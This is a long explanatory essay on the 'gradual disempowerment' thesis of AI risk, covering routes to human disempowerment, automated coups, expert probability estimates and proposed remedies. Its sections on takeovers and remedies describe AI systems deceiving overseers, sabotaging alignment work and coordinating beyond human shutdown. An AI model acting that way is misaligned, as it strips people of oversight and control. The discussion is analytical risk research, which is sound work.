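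It seems unlikely that nobody powerful would object for seventy years, since the companies' owners have to live on the same planet as everyone else. A reader of the 2021 story asked how a company that was aligned with its shareholders would end up using its resources against their interests. The story doesn't answer this, because its companies pursue opaque goals left over from training, and their AI has already stopped doing what the owners want. Critch's answer in 2024 was that some owners wouldn't mind.

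### Ideologies that machines keep alive

Critch uses *successionism* to mean accepting machines as a species that will replace humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. He lists several ways people come to accept this. Some think of AI as humanity's children, and others may love an AI companion more than they do people. Some think humanity deserves to end. Others only want to finish a project or make their own group powerful, and don't much care what happens afterwards. A company run by such people could cause a catastrophe even if its AI obeyed perfectly.

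After talking to hundreds of colleagues, Critch guessed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. This is only an impression, and the people who discuss extinction with Critch are not a random sample of developers.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that machines could keep a ruinous ideology going after it had destroyed its human followers. For an ideology that is popular among machines to kill everyone, its supporters would also have to gain control of land, weapons or food, perhaps by winning legal rights and property for AI systems.

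Duvenaud expects many people to help with this, some because they love particular AI systems and others because they want to be on the winning side. He mentions that OpenAI tried to retire its GPT-4o model in August 2025, then restored it because attached users protested. But the company removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, so attached users don't yet have much power.

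The weak point of this route to extinction is that most people don't want to die. One commenter on Critch's 2024 post thought that people who strongly oppose extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. The commenter thought the harder problems would be agreeing that extinction was coming and choosing a policy to prevent it, and hoped that AI could help with both.

### States that abandon or attack their citizens

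Kulveit and colleagues think that if a state no longer needed its citizens, its officials might come to see human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk, and remove people from one process after another. Eventually the state might go beyond ignoring its citizens and treat them mainly as a threat to manage.

Duvenaud suggests why even leaders who don't want to be tyrants might do this. When a government payment is people's only income, campaigning for a bigger one is their only way to get richer. He expects many unemployed citizens to become full-time activists and compares them to baby birds calling for food. If a government let them all protest as effectively as people can now, it might be unable to function. In 2022, truck drivers occupied the centre of Canada's capital for weeks over a vaccine rule. Duvenaud points out that in an automated economy protesters wouldn't have big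 trucks, and the government would have less reason to let people move around freely.

He also says that even the worst governments have killed only a small fraction of their people, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Cambodia, one of his examples, suggests that being needed never protected people very well. The Khmer Rouge depended on Cambodians to grow rice, yet caused the deaths of about a fifth of them in less than four years.

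It isn't clear that rivalry between countries would force leaders to abandon their citizens. Duvenaud mentions work by MacInnes and colleagues on how competition between states limits how much they can spend on welfare. An applicant to the 2025 workshop on civilisation after AGI responded with a game-theory model in which two rival powers can both keep spending heavily on welfare. That result would be encouraging if the United States and China were the only serious competitors, but it may not hold with more than two.

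For this route to end in extinction, governments everywhere would have to turn on their people, including the friends and families of those in charge, or let them die. It is easy to imagine one brutal government doing this, but much harder to explain why every government would do so while humans still led any of them.

### A weakened state and a sudden takeover

Duvenaud argues that automation makes coups easier. A plotter now has to persuade many commanders and soldiers, any of whom might arrest him. If a few administrators controlled a robot army, he would need only their cooperation or their passwords. Today, if someone announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can call a soldier they know and ask whether it's true. With a robot army, they might not know who was in charge until the robots started enforcing someone's orders.

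This is close to the future that Duvenaud considers most likely, in which some gradual loss of influence prepares the way for a faster one. One of his co-authors wrote in the forum discussion that much of their interest in gradual disempowerment came from its potential to make a takeover more likely, and admitted that the paper doesn't explain this connection very well.

The slow part of this route doesn't have to be permanent. A few years in which the army is automated and few people understand how the government works might be enough to make a takeover possible. But somebody still has to seize power, either a person such as a general, which would leave a few people ruling, or an AI system acting against its owners' wishes, which would mean alignment had failed. This may be the most plausible of the routes, but it gives little support to the paper's more unusual claim that people could lose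 everything without a takeover.

### Comfort without control

Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost their economic influence to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor control. Most of the economy might consist of computing that people cannot follow and that serves purposes they did not choose. The researchers would consider this an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer use the world's resources for its own ends.

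Duvenaud expects even a good future to be mostly automated, and he doesn't object to machines making the decisions. His test of a good future is whether people would approve if the AI systems asked them how things were going. That test seems too weak by itself, since a system that shapes what people want could easily get their approval. People would be safer if they could also change the arrangement when they didn't approve.

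Wiblin asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems had experiences and the future served them instead of people. Duvenaud answered that people who remained in control could still choose such a future, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the best outcome were one in which existing people lost everything.

A comfortable arrangement might also be hard to maintain. If the state pays every human enough to live well, someone has to decide who counts as human and how many children people may have. Otherwise large families, or software copies of people, could claim more and more of the money. Duvenaud thinks this would create a new kind of natural selection, in which the groups best at qualifying for support multiply.

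Whether comfort without control is a catastrophe depends on values and on whether the loss of control is permanent, which is the hardest part to establish. Years of good treatment wouldn't show that people are safe. Duvenaud compares people in this position to a turkey that the farmer feeds every day.

### The cost of keeping people alive

Extinction seems less likely because preventing it might cost very little. A participant in the forum discussion estimated that food accounts for about 1% of world output. That looks low, since farming alone accounts for about 4%, but even 4% of today's output would be only 0.04% of an economy a hundred times as large. In an economy that size, a single company that cared slightly about people might be able to feed everyone.

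Wiblin made the same point about space. By the time machines needed the whole surface of the Earth, they would probably be expanding beyond it, and the Earth holds a negligible fraction of the solar system's resources. He expected people to have agreed on a protected share by then, unless something had already killed them.

Duvenaud asked who would make that agreement. He imagined a monkey living in a jungle beside a growing city. A government that controlled the whole city could decide to protect the jungle. Without one, whoever lives next to the jungle may want a little more land, and it doesn't help the monkey that the rest of the city has plenty. People might even come to think taking the land was right. Duvenaud imagined critics calling it "criminally decadent" for a few families to occupy an acre that could support millions of simulated minds.

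Measuring the cost in money also hides how much land people use. Farms and pasture cover almost half of the world's habitable land. Eating less meat or making food in factories could reduce this a lot, but feeding eight billion people would still take far more land than a few reserves would provide.

Present-day hunger is a useful comparison. The World Food Programme has estimated that about $40 billion a year, less than 0.04% of world output, could end hunger by 2030. Yet around 670 million people went hungry in 2024. People don't always prevent suffering, even when it would be cheap. But governments and charities do feed many people who have nothing to offer them, and very few of the hungry starve to death.

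Keeping people alive would take few resources, which is a good reason to doubt that everyone would die, as long as someone powerful wants people to live. It is much less reassuring about control, because people, like a farmer's cattle, could be kept fed without having any say in how they are treated.

### Would a few people stay in charge?

The forum critic who listed three conditions that would make complete disempowerment unlikely expected power to end up with a small group of humans, or with AI systems that were misaligned in the ordinary sense. The critic couldn't see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. They asked for a simple story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible and which ended with AI systems colonising the stars for purposes no human endorsed while the remaining people slowly starved.

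One of the paper's authors replied that much of the harm would come from competition, so no single person could stop it. A chief executive can close a department that is doing harm, but she can't easily end a practice that all her competitors have adopted, because her company would fall behind and the practice would continue elsewhere. The author agreed that the law probably wouldn't give AI systems strong rights too early, but expected them to acquire decision-making power in practice. Another participant added that an AI system wouldn't need legal rights if it could find a person willing to lend it a name and a bank account.

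These replies explain how owners might come to dislike what their companies do, but they don't explain why the owners would stop getting the profits. The production web comes closest to the story the critic wanted, but its companies no longer pursue their owners' goals. If AI systems remain aligned with whoever owns them, rule by a few people still seems more likely than rule by no one.

Rule by a few could also be an existential catastrophe. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Existential risk* lists permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction. In IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the philosopher Émile Torres points out that many people use the term only for threats to the survival of the species, whereas Bostrom's definition also covers outcomes that humanity could survive. Under Bostrom's definition or Ord's, whether rule by a few qualifies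 depends on how long it lasts and how the rulers use their power. A hundred families who shared their wealth and let everyone live as they liked might waste little of humanity's potential, though everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, his heirs quarrelled or his soldiers changed sides. An automated army might never change sides, and a ruler could order AI systems to enforce his wishes after his death. Duvenaud notes that every past attempt to make an empire's values permanent has failed, but he expects future rulers to have much stronger tools. It may matter very little to people outside the ruling group whether a few humans or no humans are in charge. The distinction is still very important for prevention, because making AI obey its owners reduces the risk that machines end up in control and may increase the risk that a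 few people do.

### What the experts' numbers mean

Hardly anyone has published a probability for gradual disempowerment alone. The closest is Critch's 2024 estimate. He gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave a further 50% chance that people would survive that danger but gradually hand over the Earth to AI, then die from pollution, exhausted resources, war or some combination.

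Critch explained in the comments that the two outcomes don't overlap, so he put the probability that everyone will be dead by 2050 at 85%. By his figures, if people avoid the early loss of control, the gradual process still has about a 77% chance of killing them (50 divided by 65). One reader doubted that gradual extinction would have time to happen, since technology powerful enough to replace all human industry could probably kill everyone much faster, by accident or on purpose.

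Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. Wiblin had asked him to divide his estimate between gradual and sudden disempowerment, but he gave a single total. By doom he meant that almost everything he values would be gone. People might not literally be dead but exist only as poor-quality digital copies that nobody ever runs. He said his estimate would be only 5% to 10% if he counted a future full of flourishing non-human competitors as good.

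Other well-known estimates are about AI risk in general. Torres (2025) cites Ord's estimate of a roughly one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of a more than 95% chance of human annihilation. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They asked different groups slightly different questions, none of which separated slow disempowerment from sudden takeover.

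| Source | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Critch | 35% | Extinction after losing control of an early AGI |
| Critch | A further 50% | Extinction after gradually ceding control to AI |
| Duvenaud | 70–80% | Almost everything he values is gone by 2100 |
| Duvenaud | 5–10% | The same, if flourishing non-human competitors count as good |
| Ord | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century |
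| Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Human annihilation |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI advances |
| AI researchers, median | 10% | The same outcome, caused by an inability to control AI |

The researchers' answers are inconsistent. A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than all kinds combined. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave the higher median. The wording of the questions seems to have affected the answers about as much as the researchers' knowledge did.

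Duvenaud's estimate would fall by more than half under a different judgement about which beings' lives are worthwhile, even though the predicted events would stay the same. The estimate also depends on his expectation that competition will defeat any attempt at global control, and he told Wiblin that nobody should take his answer on that question very seriously. Critch has long practised forecasting privately, but that is not a track record of predicting extinctions, and nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction.

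A question about disasters could miss gradual disempowerment entirely. Sienicki and Sienicki calculate the total existential risk as

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Here E is any of the permanent outcomes, C is a civilisation-wide catastrophe caused by AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all the permanent outcomes if such a catastrophe happens. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% and Q is 90%. The risk of a permanent outcome following a catastrophe is then 2%. If there is also a 5% chance that people permanently lose control without a catastrophe, the total risk is 7%, and most of it comes from futures without a catastrophe.

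In 2025 Turan, the co-author who runs Metaculus, was working with others on questions that would let forecasters disagree more precisely about gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud suggested asking about the rate of sexually transmitted diseases. A steep fall might mean people had withdrawn into virtual reality and stopped meeting each other, but it might also mean doctors had gotten much better at preventing infections.

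## The remedies the paper proposed

Kulveit and colleagues suggest improving measurement, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening the influence of people, and learning how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems responsive to human values.

### Limiting what AI may do

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI autonomy in some fields, and stop AI systems from owning assets. Governments could also tax AI revenue, give some of the money to people, and use the rest to subsidise human work in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues also want cultural norms that favour human influence and discourage AI that nobody can hold to account.

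Oversight keeps people in positions where they can refuse an order or make an exception, but it is expensive and easy to reduce to a formality. Suppose a law requires an officer to decide each of the 200,000 disability benefit applications a country receives every year. At two hours each, this takes about 250 officers, who cost €12.5 million. If officers instead spend five minutes approving a software recommendation for each application, the agency needs about ten of them and saves roughly €12 million. A person still signs every decision, so the agency has obeyed the law, but the software does nearly all the deciding. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud predicted that politicians would keep promising human oversight, competition would keep making it ineffective, and frustrated voters would turn to the next politician who made the same promise.

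Banning AI systems from owning property would help ensure that the income from machines always belongs to a human. The ban would cause little disruption now, since few businesses depend on AI systems having property. But a person could still hold a bank account in her own name and let software make every decision about the money. Duvenaud expects that, for the foreseeable future, someone will try at least once a month to give an AI a bitcoin wallet and tell it to make money.

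Subsidies for human work have a different weakness. Suppose a translator costs her employer €40,000 a year and software can do the same work for €2,000. A €38,000 subsidy lets her keep her job, but if she goes on strike, the employer can switch to the software at no extra cost. The subsidy protects her income, and perhaps her skills, but it doesn't restore her bargaining power unless the government also forbids the employer from replacing her.

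Norms cost little and need no inspectors. For example, if people expect a human judge, a court that uses a machine instead will lose their respect. But norms are part of the culture that AI may be changing. Duvenaud expects AI systems to make the most admired culture, and people who stand up for human values to seem backward and, before long, irrelevant.

Kulveit and colleagues consider these limits mostly stopgaps, because the more value people give up by following a rule, the more they gain by getting around it. Suppose obeying a rule costs a company €1 million a year. Inspectors catch one offender in ten and fine it €20 million, so breaking the rule costs €2 million on average and the company obeys. If better AI raises the cost of obeying to €5 million, breaking the rule becomes cheaper unless the government raises the fine above €50 million or catches more offenders. The government would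 have to keep tightening enforcement as AI improved, while companies spent some of their growing profits on lobbying against it.

Making countries obey is even harder, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind the others. One of the paper's authors later wrote that red tape against gradual disempowerment was basically doomed in the long term but pretty crucial in the short term.

In the simulations described earlier, safeguards only delayed the loss of human capacity, which is useful if people use the extra time well. Sahoo therefore proposes deliberate inefficiency. Long-term work would have its own budget, which only a supermajority could change. People would also deliberate on major decisions even where AI might decide better, because they lose the ability to deliberate if they stop doing it. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, a deliberately inefficient government would face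 strong pressure to abandon the policy.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues against stopping AI from replacing people once there is strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. In that case, insisting on human decisions might be like letting a ten-year-old decide. If software assessed disability claims more accurately than officers do, the oversight law would leave some disabled people without money they were entitled to. Limits on replacing people are therefore easier to justify while nobody knows how far to trust the AI.

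### Strengthening human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, and laws and AI outputs that people can understand. They also propose AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, better tools for forecasting and bargaining, and institutions that would keep serving people they no longer needed. Tools that help people understand and negotiate are useful in their own right, so people have less reason to bypass them.

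Understandable laws would let people deal with a court or ministry without a machine's help, but they might be less precise. A ten-page tax law is easier to read than a thousand-page one, but it leaves more unusual cases to officials' judgement. Similarly, a company that used only AI reasoning its staff could follow might lose business to a less careful rival.

Faster democracy is difficult because people have limited time. If a government asked its citizens about new proposals every week, most wouldn't read them, and the few who did would have too much say. AI delegates could read the proposals for everyone.

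Suppose a regional government wants to let a data-centre company take cooling water from a river. The plan is 900 pages long, and the region's 60,000 residents have 30 days to comment. A market gardener has no time to read it, so her delegate reads it for her. The delegate finds that the company may keep pumping until the river falls below the intake of her pump, and asks whether she would prefer compensation or a stricter limit. She chooses the limit. The delegate then talks to other residents' delegates and finds that most of them would accept the data centre if the company stored water in winter for use in summer. The delegates submit a joint proposal with a cost estimate.

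| | Before automation | After automation, without delegates | After automation, with delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who comment | 150 | 150 | 12,000 |
| Can they agree on a joint proposal in time? | Rarely | Rarely | Usually |
| Share of the region's revenue that depends on residents' work | 80% | 5% | 5% |

The delegates have restored a good deal of explicit alignment. The gardener knows what the plan would do to her, and she can object in time, together with her neighbours. But the last row hasn't changed, because a delegate can't make the region need its residents' work again. Before automation, a government that angered 12,000 residents risked strikes and lost revenue. Now it can reject their proposal, approve the original plan and lose almost nothing until the next election. The residents may still win if the election is fair and the courts are independent, but they have little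 else to rely on.

If each delegate adds a ten-page statement about its own resident, the officials will receive 120,000 pages and need AI to summarise them. The residents' influence then depends partly on what the summary leaves out.

### Who would make the delegates loyal?

Greenblatt doubted that aligned AI would leave everyone powerless, but he thinks such representatives are one of the best remedies for people worried about that outcome. *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), which he wrote in about an hour and a half, explains how to get them. The "intelligence curse" is the closely related worry that powerful people and institutions will stop investing in ordinary people once AI does the work.

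Greenblatt's favourite proposal is *mandatory interoperability*. AI companies would have to let other firms retrain their models to serve particular users, or hand the models to secure third parties that would allow it. Many firms could then compete to offer the version most loyal to the user, while the original companies still earned money from the underlying model. Some countries have similarly made telephone network owners let competitors use their lines. The scheme would still need safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons, and Greenblatt wants to prevent AI companies from using their terms of service to regain control.

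Readers pointed out that this might not help much if the companies kept better models for themselves. Greenblatt's answer is to make them release new models more often. One reader also thought delegates would arrive too late. While AI was still weak, the results would depend on the skill and attention of the people using it, so corporate legal teams would do better than a tired worker. By the time AI was good enough that the worker's skill didn't matter, she might already have lost her influence. The same reader asked what a delegate could do for someone who had nothing to bargain with because robots were better at everything.

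The reader also expected powerful people to take over any system that gave everyone a loyal AI. A government might reasonably ask these AI delegates to put the law before their users' wishes, and then rewrite the law. Another participant replied that the powerful are not a single group. Parties, courts and companies want different things, and some of them would probably defend the system against the rest. This is a fair point about a country with several centres of power, but it is weaker where one party controls the courts and the companies.

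Duvenaud also worries about who will write the instructions. AI companies train their models to follow written principles, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. He expects governments to fight over these documents, perhaps at first by adding a line that favours some group of voters, and wants people to take them as seriously as national constitutions. He also thinks people may get truly loyal AI only when they physically own it, and would be delighted if someone found a way to give everyone open models that couldn't help with terrorism. Some countries might attract users by letting them write their own instructions, as Ireland attracts companies with low taxes, but he suspects even those countries would add a line telling the AI not to conspire against them.

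### Forecasting, bargaining and durable institutions

Duvenaud, Alec Radford, who is one of the creators of GPT, and a few others are trying to train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930. They can then ask a model for newspaper headlines from 1940 and check how much probability it assigns to the real ones. If a forecasting method works on the past, they can apply it to a current model and ask about 2035. Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is hard, and the questions themselves can give away the answer. Duvenaud says that if a visitor from the future asked him whether Lithuania was going to invade Canada, he would start to worry about it.

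He especially wants forecasts of what would happen under different policies. A politician who proposed an expensive agreement could then point to a neutral model that predicted disaster without it. Such forecasts could help if leaders disagree about the danger, but they won't give leaders the means to enforce an agreement.

Better bargaining tools might provide those means. In the interview, Wiblin described an idea from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which the United States and China would jointly inspect an AI system and confirm that it had no secret loyalties and would keep to their agreement. They would then give it enough military power to enforce the agreement on both countries. That could end an arms race, but it could also make a bad agreement permanent. Duvenaud supports work on such tools but warns that AI systems would find them easier to use than people would. The same technology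 could help AI systems coordinate with each other and form organisations that nobody could easily shut down.

The hardest item on the list is an institution that keeps serving people after it has stopped needing them. One approach, suggested by Norway's investment fund, is to decide how the money will benefit people before the government can do without them. Another is to divide control of AI. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, told Qureshi in December 2025 that she was excited about giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A parliament with its own models could check what a minister's models were doing, but good analysis would not be enough if the minister controlled all the machines that carried out parliament's decisions.

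In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that institutional solutions alone won't be stable, and that technology should also keep people economically relevant for as long as possible. Workshop Labs, a company that grew out of this work, plans to train an assistant on each customer's own knowledge and let the customer keep what it earns. Duvenaud advises the company but expects the value of such personal knowledge to fall to zero eventually, and he fears that helping everyone automate themselves could speed up the process. Greenblatt doubts that general efforts to make people more productive with AI would accomplish much, because companies already have huge incentives to do this. He adds that such efforts might also speed up AI development.

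### Ecosystem alignment

*Ecosystem alignment* is the paper's name for keeping a whole society of interacting humans and AIs responsive to human values. Loyal AI assistants for a tenant and a landlord, for example, don't by themselves produce a good housing market. Work on ecosystem alignment would study how the market's rules, the assistants and their users must fit together to produce one.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest drawing on systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science. Ecologists know something about how a whole system changes when one species loses its role in it. Institutional economists study why some rules survive even when individuals would gain by breaking them, and complexity scientists study how small changes can add up to sudden ones. None of these fields has a theory that a government could apply to an economy full of AI, so for now the proposal is more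 a research programme than a remedy.

Part of the difficulty is that individuals and institutions influence each other. One of the paper's authors later explained that a healthy democracy has a constitution, representatives and police, but also citizens who want these things, partly because their society has taught them to. Giving individuals more power isn't a complete solution if institutions shape what individuals want. The author would like a game theory that could describe both people and the groups they form as agents, which might explain, for instance, why the United States Constitution has not led to centralised power.

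The same author guesses that people may have to wait for early, aligned AGI to solve this problem. Greenblatt also thinks that loyal AI advisers could study it when necessary. Both plans require AI that is good at understanding societies as well as at programming, and people who still have enough influence to act on its conclusions. Success could also be dangerous, because anyone who learned how to steer a civilisation might try to do it alone.

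Planning is harder without a positive vision, because people can't work towards a future that nobody has described. Wiblin said that for a good future, people would have to avoid losing control early, mistreating machines that can suffer, fixing today's values forever, and destroying each other in a war. They would also have to prevent any group from growing faster than the rest until it dominated everyone. Some of these aims conflict. Preventing any group from growing too fast might take a powerful world government, which could then fix its own values forever.

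Duvenaud and his co-authors held a workshop in July 2025 on whether any good, stable futures existed. By his account it reached no decisive answer, but it did produce a few concrete ideas. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI organisation Transluce, suggested filling the internet with examples of AI doing valuable work in a moral way, so that new models trained on that text would behave better by default. Duvenaud liked having a specific proposal to discuss, but didn't think it fully solved any of the problems.

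### Misaligned AI and human power grabs

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, questions whether these remedies address the right danger. The critic guesses that a future in which aligned AI leaves all humans powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If so, measures that preserve human participation may not address the main dangers. An official who signs benefits decisions can't correct software that is deceiving her, and a person would be worse off with an AI delegate that secretly worked for someone else.

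Human power grabs also need different remedies. A tax on AI revenue would not stop a general from seizing an automated army, and he would control the revenue if he took power. Testing military AI for secret loyalties and requiring several people to approve its most dangerous uses would be more useful. Some of the paper's proposals would still help, particularly widespread access to loyal AI and better checks between institutions.

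A remedy for one danger can make another worse. One of the paper's authors gives the example of moving all advanced AI development into a single national laboratory. This would probably reduce racing between companies and therefore the risk of misaligned AI, but it might make a coup easier and leave citizens with less power over the state.

The critic also thinks much of this work could wait. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but not trying to seize power, and that condition may not last. Millions of AI systems could work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. If they made real progress, AI would become more and more aligned. If they sabotaged the work, the problem would become the more familiar one of AI seeking power. The critic accepts that partial misalignment could persist if the systems failed to help without sabotaging anything,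 but thinks people would probably notice this. Companies might also solve the technical problem and still choose to sell flattering, addictive assistants. The critic accepts that gradual disempowerment would be a useful way to think about the last two cases.

### From stopgaps to a ban

The paper's authors have since emphasised different remedies. Duvenaud favours better forecasting, institutions and coordination, and also thinks ordinary research on preventing loss of control is still badly underfunded. He warns against making large sacrifices on his word alone, especially ones that would weaken liberal freedoms.

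Krueger has gone much further. In a January 2026 essay for a study on human resilience in the AI age, he wrote that the main thing to do now was to ban the development of more powerful AI systems internationally (Krueger, 2026). He said other mitigations "may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level." He expected AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in about five years unless something changed, and thought human extinction, whether sudden or gradual, might be more likely than not. He also complained that the survey's questions seemed to assume humans would continue to exist.

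In *AI is not inevitable* (November 2025), he had already proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, with governments verifying that others did the same. His non-profit, Evitable, argues that such an agreement could support an indefinite pause without mass surveillance or central control over AI. It mentions gradual disempowerment as one reason for a pause. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* (2026) reports that he would rely mainly on governments, above all those of the United States and China, to enforce the limits.

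A ban would give up far more value than a rule about benefits officers, so by the paper's reasoning the temptation to break it would be enormous. But it has two advantages over the paper's other limits. If every major country complied, none would fall behind the others because of it. Inspectors could also monitor a small number of chip factories instead of every office that uses AI.

Krueger compares his plan to the control of nuclear weapons, which has slowed their spread without stopping it. He thinks superintelligence might be easier to prevent because nobody has built it yet. In other ways, chips are harder to control than nuclear weapons, since they already have many profitable uses and better software might let developers do more with any they kept.

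A ban on more powerful systems would also leave existing ones in use. Companies could spend years replacing staff with those systems, though they would have fewer machines to run them on if governments got rid of the chips. Not all of Krueger's co-authors have adopted his position, but one has written that people should at least consider whether the best future is one in which nobody ever builds AGI.
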